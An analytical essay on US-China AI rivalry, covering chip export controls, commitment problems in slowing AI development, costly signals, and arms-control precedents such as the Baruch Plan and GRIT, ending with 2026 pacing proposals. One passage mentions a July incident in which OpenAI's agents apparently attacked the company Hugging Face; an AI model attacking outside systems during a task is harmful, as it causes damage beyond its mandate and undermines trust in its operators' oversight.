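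China also retaliated, first by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023. On December 3, 2024, one day after the United States announced a new round of controls, China banned the sale of both metals to American buyers. The timing makes the ban one of the clearest cases of an American step provoking a Chinese one. Xi complained in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment" of China, and in April 2025 he called for a national effort to master advanced chips.

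The events of mid-2025 are harder to interpret. In July the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again. If fear of being cut off had been driving China's chip program, the decision should have eased that fear a little. Instead, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws, discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September told the largest ones to stop buying another Nvidia chip. One explanation is that China had always planned to replace American chips and was now close enough to begin. Another is that three years of controls had convinced China that any supply could end overnight. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also said publicly that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a reason to refuse a concession it might otherwise have accepted.

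Export controls on chips can make a rival country try harder and still slow its progress. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not money. Chinese models remained several months behind American ones, which suggests that the controls neither stopped China nor put it in the lead. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe that alternative, and smuggling and distillation make it hard to estimate.

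There is little public evidence that the controls have made the Chinese government race toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race nor official statements about beating the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of such a race. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This evidence would not reveal a secret program. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start to race if the American story becomes accepted there.

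So far, the evidence supports a limited version of the security dilemma. The controls pushed China to replace American chips faster and to use its control of critical minerals against the United States. They have not visibly produced the desperate rush the theory predicts when a country fears for its survival, perhaps because Chinese leaders do not yet believe the American lead threatens China's.

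### The case for building a lead anyway

The Cairo Review quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a contest between the United States and China "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He and others who now want a larger lead can reply that China had its own reasons to compete, so the United States can't end the contest by refusing to take part and can only affect how close it is.

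A close race is dangerous because neither side can be careful without risking falling behind, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If China would have built its own chips eventually, the export controls harm the United States less than they seem to, because they speed up chipmaking that was going to happen anyway. The controls may still slow China in the years that matter most, if Amodei is right that the most dangerous period will end long before Chinese chipmakers catch up.

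China might also stop trying to catch up if the lead were large enough, as discouraged followers do in models of patent races. In that way, the lead condition could produce restraint on both sides. A government that has far less computing power than its rival, and mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, might decide it does not need the best model.

Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that speeding up general AI could strengthen strategic stability and make war less likely. Advanced AI might help governments monitor agreements and avoid the misjudgments that start wars. This would work only if a government trusted the AI's advice in a crisis, and its rival might be trying to manipulate the same system.

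The theory behind building up arms to get an agreement comes from political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Arms races and arms control* (2000). Kydd noted that game theorists had paid less attention to the hawks' view of arms races than to its alternatives. In the spiral model, which draws on the security dilemma, states arm because they fear each other, so a build-up makes things worse. In the deterrence model, a state keeps racing because it thinks it might win. Kydd's version of the deterrence model shows how a state can use a build-up to persuade a weaker rival that it won't win, and so get it to accept limits.

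A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose China is unsure whether the United States can keep up a long race, and puts the chance that it can't at q. Racing costs China 30. If the United States drops out, China gains 100, and otherwise it gains nothing. Accepting limits is worth 20. China races if

100q − 30 > 20, or q > 0.5.

If China initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will tire, it races. The United States then builds more data centers than a country unable to sustain the race could afford. China lowers its estimate to 10 percent, which makes racing worth −20, so it accepts limits instead. The American buildup has ended the race without a war. A promise to hold back would not have ended it, because a weak country could have made the same promise.

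But the result depends on what the limits would mean for China. If accepting them would leave it permanently at the mercy of the United States, and China values that at −50, it races even if it is certain to lose, because racing lowers its payoff by only 30. The build-up may also make accepting limits worse for China, because the same data centers that show the United States can win also give it more power over a country that agrees to stop. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would make accepting limits more attractive, but only if China believed the American promises in it.

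## Would a rival believe a leader's promise to slow down?

A country that slows down only when it is ahead can do so whether or not anyone believes it. But if it also wants its rival to slow down, or at least to put up with its lead, the rival has to trust it.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One reason is that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and may gain by lying about them. The other is the commitment problem, in which one side can't make its promise believable because it will later gain by breaking it. In Fearon's version, the two states understand each other perfectly, and the weaker one rejects the promise because it knows the stronger one will later want to break it.

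In a numerical example, states A and B divide something worth 1 every year, and each values a payoff next year at 90 percent of the same payoff this year. They are evenly matched now, but from next year A would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war. A war would cause B losses worth 1.

- If B fights now, it can expect 0.5/(1 − 0.9) − 1 = 4.
- If B waits, A can demand 0.9 every year from then on, because B would do no better by fighting. Even if A gives B everything this year, B gets only 1 + (0.9 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 1.9.

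B therefore attacks, although an even split forever would have been worth 5 to each side. A would promise that split today, but it would have no reason to keep the promise next year. Fearon thought Russia had this problem in 1914. It might have promised Austria and Germany to hold back in the Balkans once its army had grown, but the promise would not have been worth making because it was obviously unenforceable.

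A leader in AI that promises to slow down has the same difficulty. It decides for itself whether its lead is secure, and it can speed up again whenever it likes. It also gains most from breaking its word when it is furthest ahead, because it is then closest to winning and its rival is least able to punish it.

Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are also commitment problems. Only one country can be first to superintelligence. The winner could share the benefits of superintelligence, or control over it, but the loser could not force the winner to share.

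Fearon also doubted that two states would fail to cooperate if each wanted to cooperate whenever the other did, since they could settle the matter by talking. If Carlsmith is right that AI is a stag hunt, talks between Washington and Beijing ought to work eventually. If they keep failing, one possible explanation is that at least one government would rather win than have both stop.

### What China would have to believe

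China could doubt that the United States was really slowing down, because a laboratory can stop releasing models and keep building better ones in private. The companies calling for a slowdown also have strong reasons not to carry it out. In a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Investors had sold AI stocks after the companies' leaders endorsed a slowdown.

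Even if China could see that the United States had slowed down, it might doubt that the slowdown would last. President Trump has reversed both Biden's order on AI safety and his own ban on selling one Nvidia chip to China, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after less than three years. The policy China likes least, however, has lasted. An article published by Fudan University in August 2026 describes an American campaign against Chinese high technology that began in Trump's first term and intensified under Biden.

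Even if the United States honored the lead condition, China would also have to worry about how it would use the lead it kept. In Amodei's example that lead is eighteen months, long enough to be decisive if Aschenbrenner is right. Fearon observed that a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Finland had a similar fear in 1939. It refused to give Stalin a few small islands because it thought he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union then invaded.

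### What would China gain by going along?

A joint slowdown would reduce the risk of an accident that harmed both countries, but it might also leave China permanently behind. In Gan's illustrative model, a country that pauses together with its rival gets a payoff of 0.9(1 + 4s) − 0.2, where s is its share of control over the outcome. Gan assumed an even split, but China's share would be smaller if a pause froze the American lead. If China pauses and the United States secretly keeps going, China gets 0.6. If both race and China expects to catch up, it gets 1.0.

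Suppose China believes there is a probability b that the United States will keep its word, and that the two will race if China refuses. China should accept if

b[0.9(1 + 4s) − 0.2] + 0.6(1 − b) > 1.0.

| China's share of control under a joint pause | China's payoff if the United States keeps its word | How likely this must be for China to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 21% |
| 30% | 1.78 | 34% |
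| 20% | 1.42 | 49% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 87% |
| 5% | 0.88 | China refuses even if certain |

A better share can therefore substitute for trust. China also needs less trust if it expects to lose the race. If racing would get it only 30 percent of the control, a race is worth 0.52 to China, and it would be slightly better off accepting the offer even if the United States cheated. A follower that thinks it is catching up is harder to persuade, and many Chinese experts think China is catching up.

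These figures assume that the United States will race if China does. Under the lead condition, the United States would slow down even if China raced, until only its reserve was left. If China believed that, it would know that by racing it could close part of the gap and still get some of the safety benefit of American caution. Believing the promise might make China less afraid of the American lead, and so less likely to try something desperate, but it would not by itself give China a reason to slow down.

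### What Chinese officials and scholars have written

Beijing had little to respond to in September 2026, because the offer to slow down came from company executives and the American government rejected it. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reported that on September 13 Trump said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The same day, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

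The Chinese commerce ministry's remark about "technological hegemony", which Stan presented as an answer to Amodei's essay, may have had a different target. The ministry had used almost the same words on September 9, three days before the essay appeared, to reject American accusations about distillation (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The remark is therefore better evidence of Chinese anger about threatened sanctions than of Beijing's views on slowing down. Still, the offer was hard to believe because Washington was threatening to punish Chinese AI companies in the same week that American executives asked for cooperation.

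Chinese commentators mostly doubted the Americans' motives. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Qi that a country that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) made a similar point by listing what the companies were still speeding up, including computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. About ten weeks later, Anthropic did delay its next model, so Ma's prediction was at least partly wrong.

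Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, told the *Global Times* that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If Beijing sees Anthropic that way, it will trust the company's promises no more than it trusts the American government's.

Others objected to the slowdown itself. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, said at a Hong Kong forum on December 2 that "development is paramount". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao would probably reject an American offer to slow down even if he believed it.

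A paper from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more measured than these comments, many of which appeared in state media. It describes a "profound deficit of trust", in which each side may view even a well-meant proposal as a competitive move. It also warns that one country may mistake the other's AI failure for a deliberate act.

Some evidence suggests that Beijing takes the danger seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping's call at a 2026 forum to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI wants an international agreement and chose the quotations to show that one is possible. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) notes that Xi and Trump agreed in May to start talks on AI between their governments. But Xi called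 for a global framework based on consensus, which does not amount to accepting a slowdown that the United States controls.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. On June 14 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work, with no country able to veto its decisions. The United States would destroy its bombs and hand over its secrets, but only in stages and after effective controls were in place. It would not give up the bomb sooner because it feared the Soviet armies in Europe and was bringing its own troops home (OSTI's *International Control*).

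Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, which only the United States had, and destroy all existing ones within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

Each plan would have put one side in danger for a period. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories and given up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and could say the controls were not yet good enough. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check for a secret Soviet bomb project, which did exist.

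Cables from Stalin's files show how the Soviet leadership handled Baruch's offer. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the United Nations in October that the plan was a way to preserve the American monopoly. But a scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because the country seemed to oppose inspection altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. On December 31 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

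The historian David Holloway describes these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but he does not think they show that Stalin wanted a deal. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash program to build the bomb, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

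If Gromyko was right, a more believable American promise would not have been enough. A scientific adviser at the talks was more hopeful. He recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a 1947 Soviet proposal closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, and thought a similar agreement in 1948 might have slowed or even prevented the arms race. This is hard to reconcile with what Gromyko said about Stalin.

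Even two governments that wanted a deal would have to settle who should go first. An American offer to relax chip controls after China accepts inspections would resemble the sequence in the Baruch Plan. China would have to reveal the size and location of its computing power while it was still behind, then wait for the United States to decide it had seen enough.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons, 1969

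On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking the Soviet Union to do anything. The program had just become fully usable after 25 years of work, with anthrax, tularemia and several other agents stored in Arkansas (Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*). The government destroyed the weapons between 1970 and 1972 and let American and foreign reporters watch.

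The Soviet Union had had a biological weapons program since the 1920s. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, its leaders decided to start a far larger one that would use genetic engineering. In April 1972 the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections, and it then broke the treaty for about twenty years.

One possible explanation is that Moscow did not believe Nixon. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that every former Soviet weapons scientist he and a colleague interviewed had attended KGB briefings claiming that the American program continued. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers and complained that the tour was superficial. Soviet officials who doubted the closure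 could suppose that the work had moved to universities and private companies. The historian Raymond Garthoff has suggested that American double agents fed Moscow false reports of a secret American program, which would have undermined the United States' own promise.

But the people at the top probably knew that the United States had really stopped. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence had access to raw reports showing this. The people who wanted a bigger program also had other reasons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, saw that Soviet biology was far behind and thought the military would pay to improve it. According to a remark often attributed to him, nobody would fund ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, was defending it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.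 Zilinskas believes Smirnov probably used the supposed American program to win them over.

Nixon's decision may have helped those skeptical officers at first, since the Americans had judged the weapons to be of little military use. If so, it was a small example of one country's restraint strengthening the other's doves, though not enough to change the outcome.

The Soviet records of the decision are still secret, and the scientists Zilinskas interviewed lacked the clearance to know how their leaders made it. On the available evidence, the disbelief was probably sincere among people lower down but mostly convenient for those who made the case at the top. Nobody could disprove the claim, because a country can hide a biological weapons laboratory inside an ordinary one. A country can hide AI research in much the same way, although large training runs are harder to hide because they use so much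 power and so many chips.

Nixon also gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, and the National Security Archive notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the renunciation in their memoirs. Even if Moscow believed it completely, it would have learned nothing about whether the United States would give up a weapon it valued.

### Costly signals

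In Fearon's model, an announcement has no effect if making it has no downside for the state, because a state will say whatever gets it the best result and the other side knows this. A signal is informative only if sending it has a downside that would deter a state that did not mean it. Fearon's examples are mostly ways of showing a willingness to fight, such as mobilizing troops. A leader that wants to show restraint must instead do something that a country planning to dominate its rival would not do.

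Suppose China thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the United States sincerely wants to slow down. A sincere leader would delay its next model by six weeks with a probability of 90 percent, and a leader that only wanted good publicity would do so with a probability of 60 percent. After seeing the delay, China should raise its estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39 percent.

If an insincere leader would make some larger sacrifice with a probability of only 10 percent, seeing that sacrifice should raise the rival's estimate that the leader is sincere to 79 percent. That is above the 49 percent China needed in the earlier example, where it would have a 20 percent share of control. The six-week delay would not be enough to reach 49 percent.

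Giving up several months of a lead could make a leader's promise credible, because a leader that meant to use the time for safety anyway would lose little, while one that wanted to dominate would lose what it valued most. This is a problem for anyone who has to persuade both Americans and Chinese. When Amodei promises that pacing will not sacrifice the American lead, he makes a slowdown easier to accept in Washington, but he also tells Beijing that the United States does not plan to give up anything it would miss.

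A company can send costly signals too. Martin reports that Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei was sincere but complained that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Such signals mainly help other American companies and the public judge how serious an executive is, and China would still have to judge whether the president agreed.

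### Inspection, irreversible steps and binding institutions

Outside inspection could show China whether the United States was slowing down, but only if China trusted the inspectors. Amodei's model for the evaluators Anthropic has let into its offices is bank supervision. Karpf doubts that they will be able to stand up to the company because, unlike bank supervisors, they don't have the force of government behind them. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges's complaint that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. If American critics are unconvinced by evaluators that an American company invited in, Chinese officials have even less reason to trust them.

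Devices attached to chips could do some of the checking without revealing a laboratory's ideas. But each country would worry about devices the other had made. Scholars at Fudan University write that American conditions on chip sales have already increased Chinese concern about tampering and hidden backdoors. The two countries would probably have to design the devices together or inspect each other's.

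A step that is hard to reverse would help China believe that a slowdown would last. The INF Treaty worked partly because a destroyed missile takes time and money to replace. A laboratory can't credibly destroy a model, since nobody can prove it kept no copy. Chips are more like missiles, and the United States could dismantle some or put them in sites where both countries would notice if someone used them for training. But either step would also reduce the large advantage in computing power that most arguments for a secure American lead depend on.

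Fearon noted that a rising state may want to give away part of its new strength so that others will not attack it. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Selling chips to China could serve the same purpose if it were part of a bargain, but the sales Trump approved in December 2025 were for money and came with no promise about how fast the United States would advance its own technology.

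In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry studied how the strongest states reassured weaker ones after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war can dominate other states, leave them to themselves, or practice what he calls strategic restraint, in which it accepts limits on how it uses its power and ties itself to institutions that are hard to leave. In return, weaker states accept an order that will still suit the winner after its advantage has faded. Ikenberry thought democracies could do this more convincingly, because other countries can watch their debates and lobby their officials. His main example is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and to many other countries through shared economic institutions.

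Ikenberry's strategic restraint limits how a state uses its power, not how fast it develops AI, so it would do most to ease China's fear of what the United States might do with the lead it kept. But the countries that accepted American leadership after 1945 were mostly afraid of the Soviet Union, which was not part of that arrangement. Realist critics, including Randall Schweller, doubted that the postwar institutions constrained the United States much. The United States can also leave agreements, as it left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

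Amodei's coalition of democracies would leave China in the Soviet Union's position, because Beijing is unlikely to accept the condition that members reject AI-powered repression. Euronews reported that China launched its own international body for AI cooperation in July 2026, so it may prefer institutions whose rules it helped write.

### What a leader would refuse

The United States could take some of these steps at once, but they tend to be the least convincing ones.

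| Step | Possible now? | What it could help China believe | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company delays a model by a few weeks | Yes, Anthropic has done it | Very little | Small |
| Evaluators work inside the companies | Yes, at Anthropic | That those companies are slowing down, if China trusts the evaluators | Small |
| Congress sets waiting periods between models | Only with a new law | That the slowdown does not depend on one company | Moderate |
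| China helps count chips and audit data centers | Not for a year or two | That the country as a whole is slowing down | Moderate, if secrets leak |
| The United States dismantles or locks up chips | Yes, though China would need a way to check | That the United States can't quickly speed up again | Large |
| The United States ends its chip controls | Yes | That it does not intend to keep China behind | Large |
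| A joint body must approve any return to full speed | No | That the slowdown will last | The United States could no longer decide alone when to protect its lead |

A government that follows the lead condition would probably refuse the last three steps, because each would reduce its lead or its freedom to defend that lead. Amodei has already ruled out relaxing the chip controls. Letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers might be acceptable if they could measure only how many chips were running and how much power the chips used. American companies would resist letting them see how the models were trained, because an inspector could remember a simple idea worth months of research.

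A leader might accept some of the larger losses if it feared the race more than losing its lead. When the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, it expected its nuclear monopoly to be temporary, but it still would not give up its bombs first.

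## When does each condition work better, and can they be combined?

The lead condition works better when a country is far ahead of a rival it can't inspect, while the matching condition works better when two countries are nearly level and can inspect each other. The choice also depends on how much the follower relies on the leader, how quickly a country would benefit from cheating, and how dangerous the technology is to both sides.

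| Situation | Lead condition | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap | **Good.** The leader can wait for months and still be ahead. | **Poor.** The follower would have to accept staying far behind. |
| Small gap | **Poor.** The leader has no months to spare. | **Good.** Both sides keep roughly equal positions. |
| No way to verify | **Fair.** The leader needs no promise from its rival, but may misjudge its lead. | **Poor.** Neither side would notice a secret program. |
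| Reliable verification | **Good.** The leader knows how much of its lead remains. | **Good.** Each side can respond soon after the other cheats. |
| Follower relies on the leader's work | **Good.** The follower slows down when the leader does, so the lead lasts longer. | **Fair.** An agreement adds less, because the follower would slow down anyway. |
| Follower is independent | **Fair.** Each month of waiting uses up a month of the lead. | **Good.** An agreement may be the only thing that slows the follower. |
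| Cheating pays off fast | **Fair.** A large reserve can absorb a surprise, but leaves fewer months for safety. | **Poor.** The cheater may win before the other side can respond. |
| Cheating pays off slowly | **Good.** The leader can manage with a small reserve. | **Good.** The other side has time to restart its own program. |
| Moderate danger | **Good.** A few months of safety work may be enough. | **Fair.** Each side is still tempted to race alone. |
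| Severe danger | **Fair.** The leader has reason to start alone, but may need more time than its lead allows. | **Good.** Racing alone is less attractive, because the winner would share in the disaster. |

The last entry assumes that both governments recognize the danger. If only the leader does, its rival has no reason to match it, and the leader can only act alone.

Both conditions work badly when the gap is small and neither side can verify the other's actions, which was roughly the position of the United States and China in 2026. Widening the gap would make the lead condition more useful but also make a freeze less acceptable to China. Better verification helps with matching without hindering a leader that wants to act alone.

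### The weaknesses of matching

The tools for verifying an AI agreement are not ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Chips could securely report facts about the code they run, inspectors could spot-check computations, and power meters could help show what kind of work a data center was doing. But a lab that learned to train the same model with half the chips could keep advancing during a freeze without breaking any limit on computing power.

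Fist and colleagues warn that without better tools, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing. Confirming that a data center has shut down is much easier than confirming that it is doing only permitted work.

A freeze also keeps the follower behind. Japan accepted this in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. In return, the Americans and British agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer in its own waters. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later. The treaty shows that a follower may accept second place for more than a decade if it gets something in return. But China may be less willing to accept it, because many Chinese experts think China is catching up,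 whereas Japan had a much smaller economy than the United States and would probably have lost an open race.

The two countries could agree to limit how far they advance instead of how fast. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead. If both countries work at half speed, China stays nine months behind. If they agree that neither may go beyond the current American level, China can keep working for nine months until it catches up. This would answer China's objection, but the United States would lose its whole lead.

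Matching also lets either government block the other's restraint by refusing to slow down. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, Bessent rejected a pause by saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was due to discuss AI with Chinese officials later that month, so he was treating his guess about China's answer as settled before the talks. A government that does not want to slow down can always use its rival's expected refusal as an excuse.

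A rival can prevent restraint more easily under the matching condition, because it only has to refuse to take part. To end the leader's restraint under the lead condition, it has to catch up, which takes months of work.

### Build a lead, then bargain

A government could use its lead to get its rival to match it. It would:

1. widen the lead through export controls, better security and action against distillation;
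2. announce how large a lead would be enough and what terms it would then offer;
3. slow down and make the offer once it reached that point;
4. continue the slowdown beyond its spare months only if inspectors confirmed that its rival had slowed down too.

Fist and colleagues support the first of these steps, arguing that a larger American lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. The plan is most likely to fail if the government leaves out the announcement, because it can then keep putting off talks, as Western leaders did in the 1950s.

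The lead might also come too late. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all AI research by 2028. Anthropic hoped the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by that same year. The effort to get ahead could make China less willing to bargain, and a government that did get far ahead might lose interest in a deal, as Nixon did when only the United States had missiles with multiple warheads.

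### Slow down alone, then ask for matching

A leader could instead slow down immediately by only the months it can spare, and ask its rival to match any further slowdown. Amodei's three steps roughly follow this pattern.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and wants to keep five months in reserve. The delay formula gives it three months of lead to spare. If it works at half speed, that lead will last six months at China's normal pace, and longer if China slows down too.

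| China's choice after six months | American response | American lead afterwards | Total delay to American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows to half speed for a year | Stays at half speed for that year | 5 months | 9 months |
| Refuses to slow down | Returns to full speed | 5 months | 3 months |
| Agrees, but secretly keeps its full pace | Stays at half speed for four months, finds out, and returns to full speed | 3 months | 5 months |

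The United States keeps its full reserve if China openly refuses to match its slowdown, but loses two months of it if China cheats. To be sure of keeping a five-month lead, it would have to be seven months ahead when matching began. It could then give up only one month of its lead on its own, by working at half speed for two months. So a leader that expects to detect cheating slowly can slow down less on its own before an agreement starts.

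China would also gain by waiting. It would close three months of the gap without slowing down itself while the United States slowed down alone, and it would stop gaining if it agreed to match. The United States could address this by giving up only 1.5 months alone and offering the other 1.5 as part of a deal. Under the deal, China would work at three-quarters speed while the United States worked at half speed, so the gap would shrink by a quarter of a month each month. After six months, China would have gained the 1.5 months and would slow to half speed as well.

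This plan depends heavily on the estimate of the lead. If the true lead were 5.4 months, the low end of the forecast by the blogger scaling01, the United States would have only 0.4 months to spare. If it gave up three months, it would unknowingly use 2.6 months of its reserve.

### Small steps that invite a reply

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more gradual approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. He thought that each superpower interpreted the other's actions in the worst way, and that a single concession would look like a trick. A series of concessions would be harder to explain away. Under his plan, a government would:

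1. announce a series of small steps and explain that their purpose is to reduce tension;
2. take each step on schedule, in a form the rival can easily check, without waiting for a promise;
3. invite the rival to reply with a step of its own choosing;
4. keep going for a while even if there is no reply, and take larger steps if there is one;
5. never give up its ability to retaliate.

Like the reserve in the lead condition, the last rule limits how much the government risks. The reply works like matching, except that the rival does not have to agree to anything first.

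President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, and within two months the two countries had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later described these events as a successful test of ideas like Osgood's. But the three nuclear powers negotiating the treaty had agreed to meet in Moscow before Kennedy spoke, and the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before, so it gave up little.

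Mikhail Gorbachev had less success. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration called it propaganda and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The closest parallel to AI is probably from 1991, when the leading country feared an accident more than an attack. President George H. W. Bush worried that the Soviet Union might lose control of its nuclear weapons as it fell apart. On September 27 he announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, without a treaty or inspections. But the weapons Bush gave up had lost most of their purpose with the end of the Cold War, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

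These cases suggest that GRIT works best when both leaders already want better relations and the first steps require giving up little. It is therefore a reasonable way to start, but a weak test of whether a country would give up an important part of its lead.

The United States could begin by publishing its research on aligning and controlling AI. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this could be worthwhile even if China published nothing in return, because it would make Chinese models safer. It also suggests giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Neither step would reveal how to build a more powerful model, as long as the government and the companies could separate safety research from their other research.

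Osgood's method requires visible steps, but the United States has hidden some of its own. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system through which the Trump administration kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to limit the release of another. Beijing cannot easily respond to this restraint because it has never seen the rules.

### The proposals of 2026

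In its paper for the September talks, the Center for American Progress did not ask for an AI treaty. It recommended that the United States ask outright whether China was open to ways of pacing AI, and then seek five results:

- an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
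- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on controlling AI;
- a statement from Trump and Xi.

The definition came from the Chinese side. In early September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, said in a post that talks should begin by separating real security threats from ordinary technological competition. It also said the United States must first show that any rules applied equally to its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers this mostly achieved, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. That seems generous, since no federal law requires the audits and the secret licensing system does not meet CCTV's demand for public rules.

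The Institute for Progress proposed a condition based on danger, not on a lead or a rival's conduct. The government would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research that posed severe risks. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power from that research to safety, defenses, or the wider use of existing AI. The proposal would still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today.

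This avoids the problem of measuring the lead, but China could still take advantage of a slower United States. The Institute for Progress therefore made 23 recommendations that include both widening the American lead and preparing for an agreement. It wants CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to have at least $84 million a year. CAISI and the AI industry would lead a consortium to develop verification tools, offer prizes for them and build a fully verifiable data center. The government would also use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability.

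These preparations would be useful under either condition, and most would not reduce the United States' lead. But some of the recommendations may conflict. The think tank also wants tighter chip controls, which could push Chinese laboratories to switch to Huawei's chips, and monitoring devices built into American chips could not track work done on Huawei's.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommended regular talks with a narrow scope. Their model is the agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. China canceled those meetings in 2022 to protest the House speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI dialogue could break down for similar reasons, so making restraint depend on the talks continuing would be risky.

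### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after Biden's presidency, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

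On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, and the talks did not cover chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

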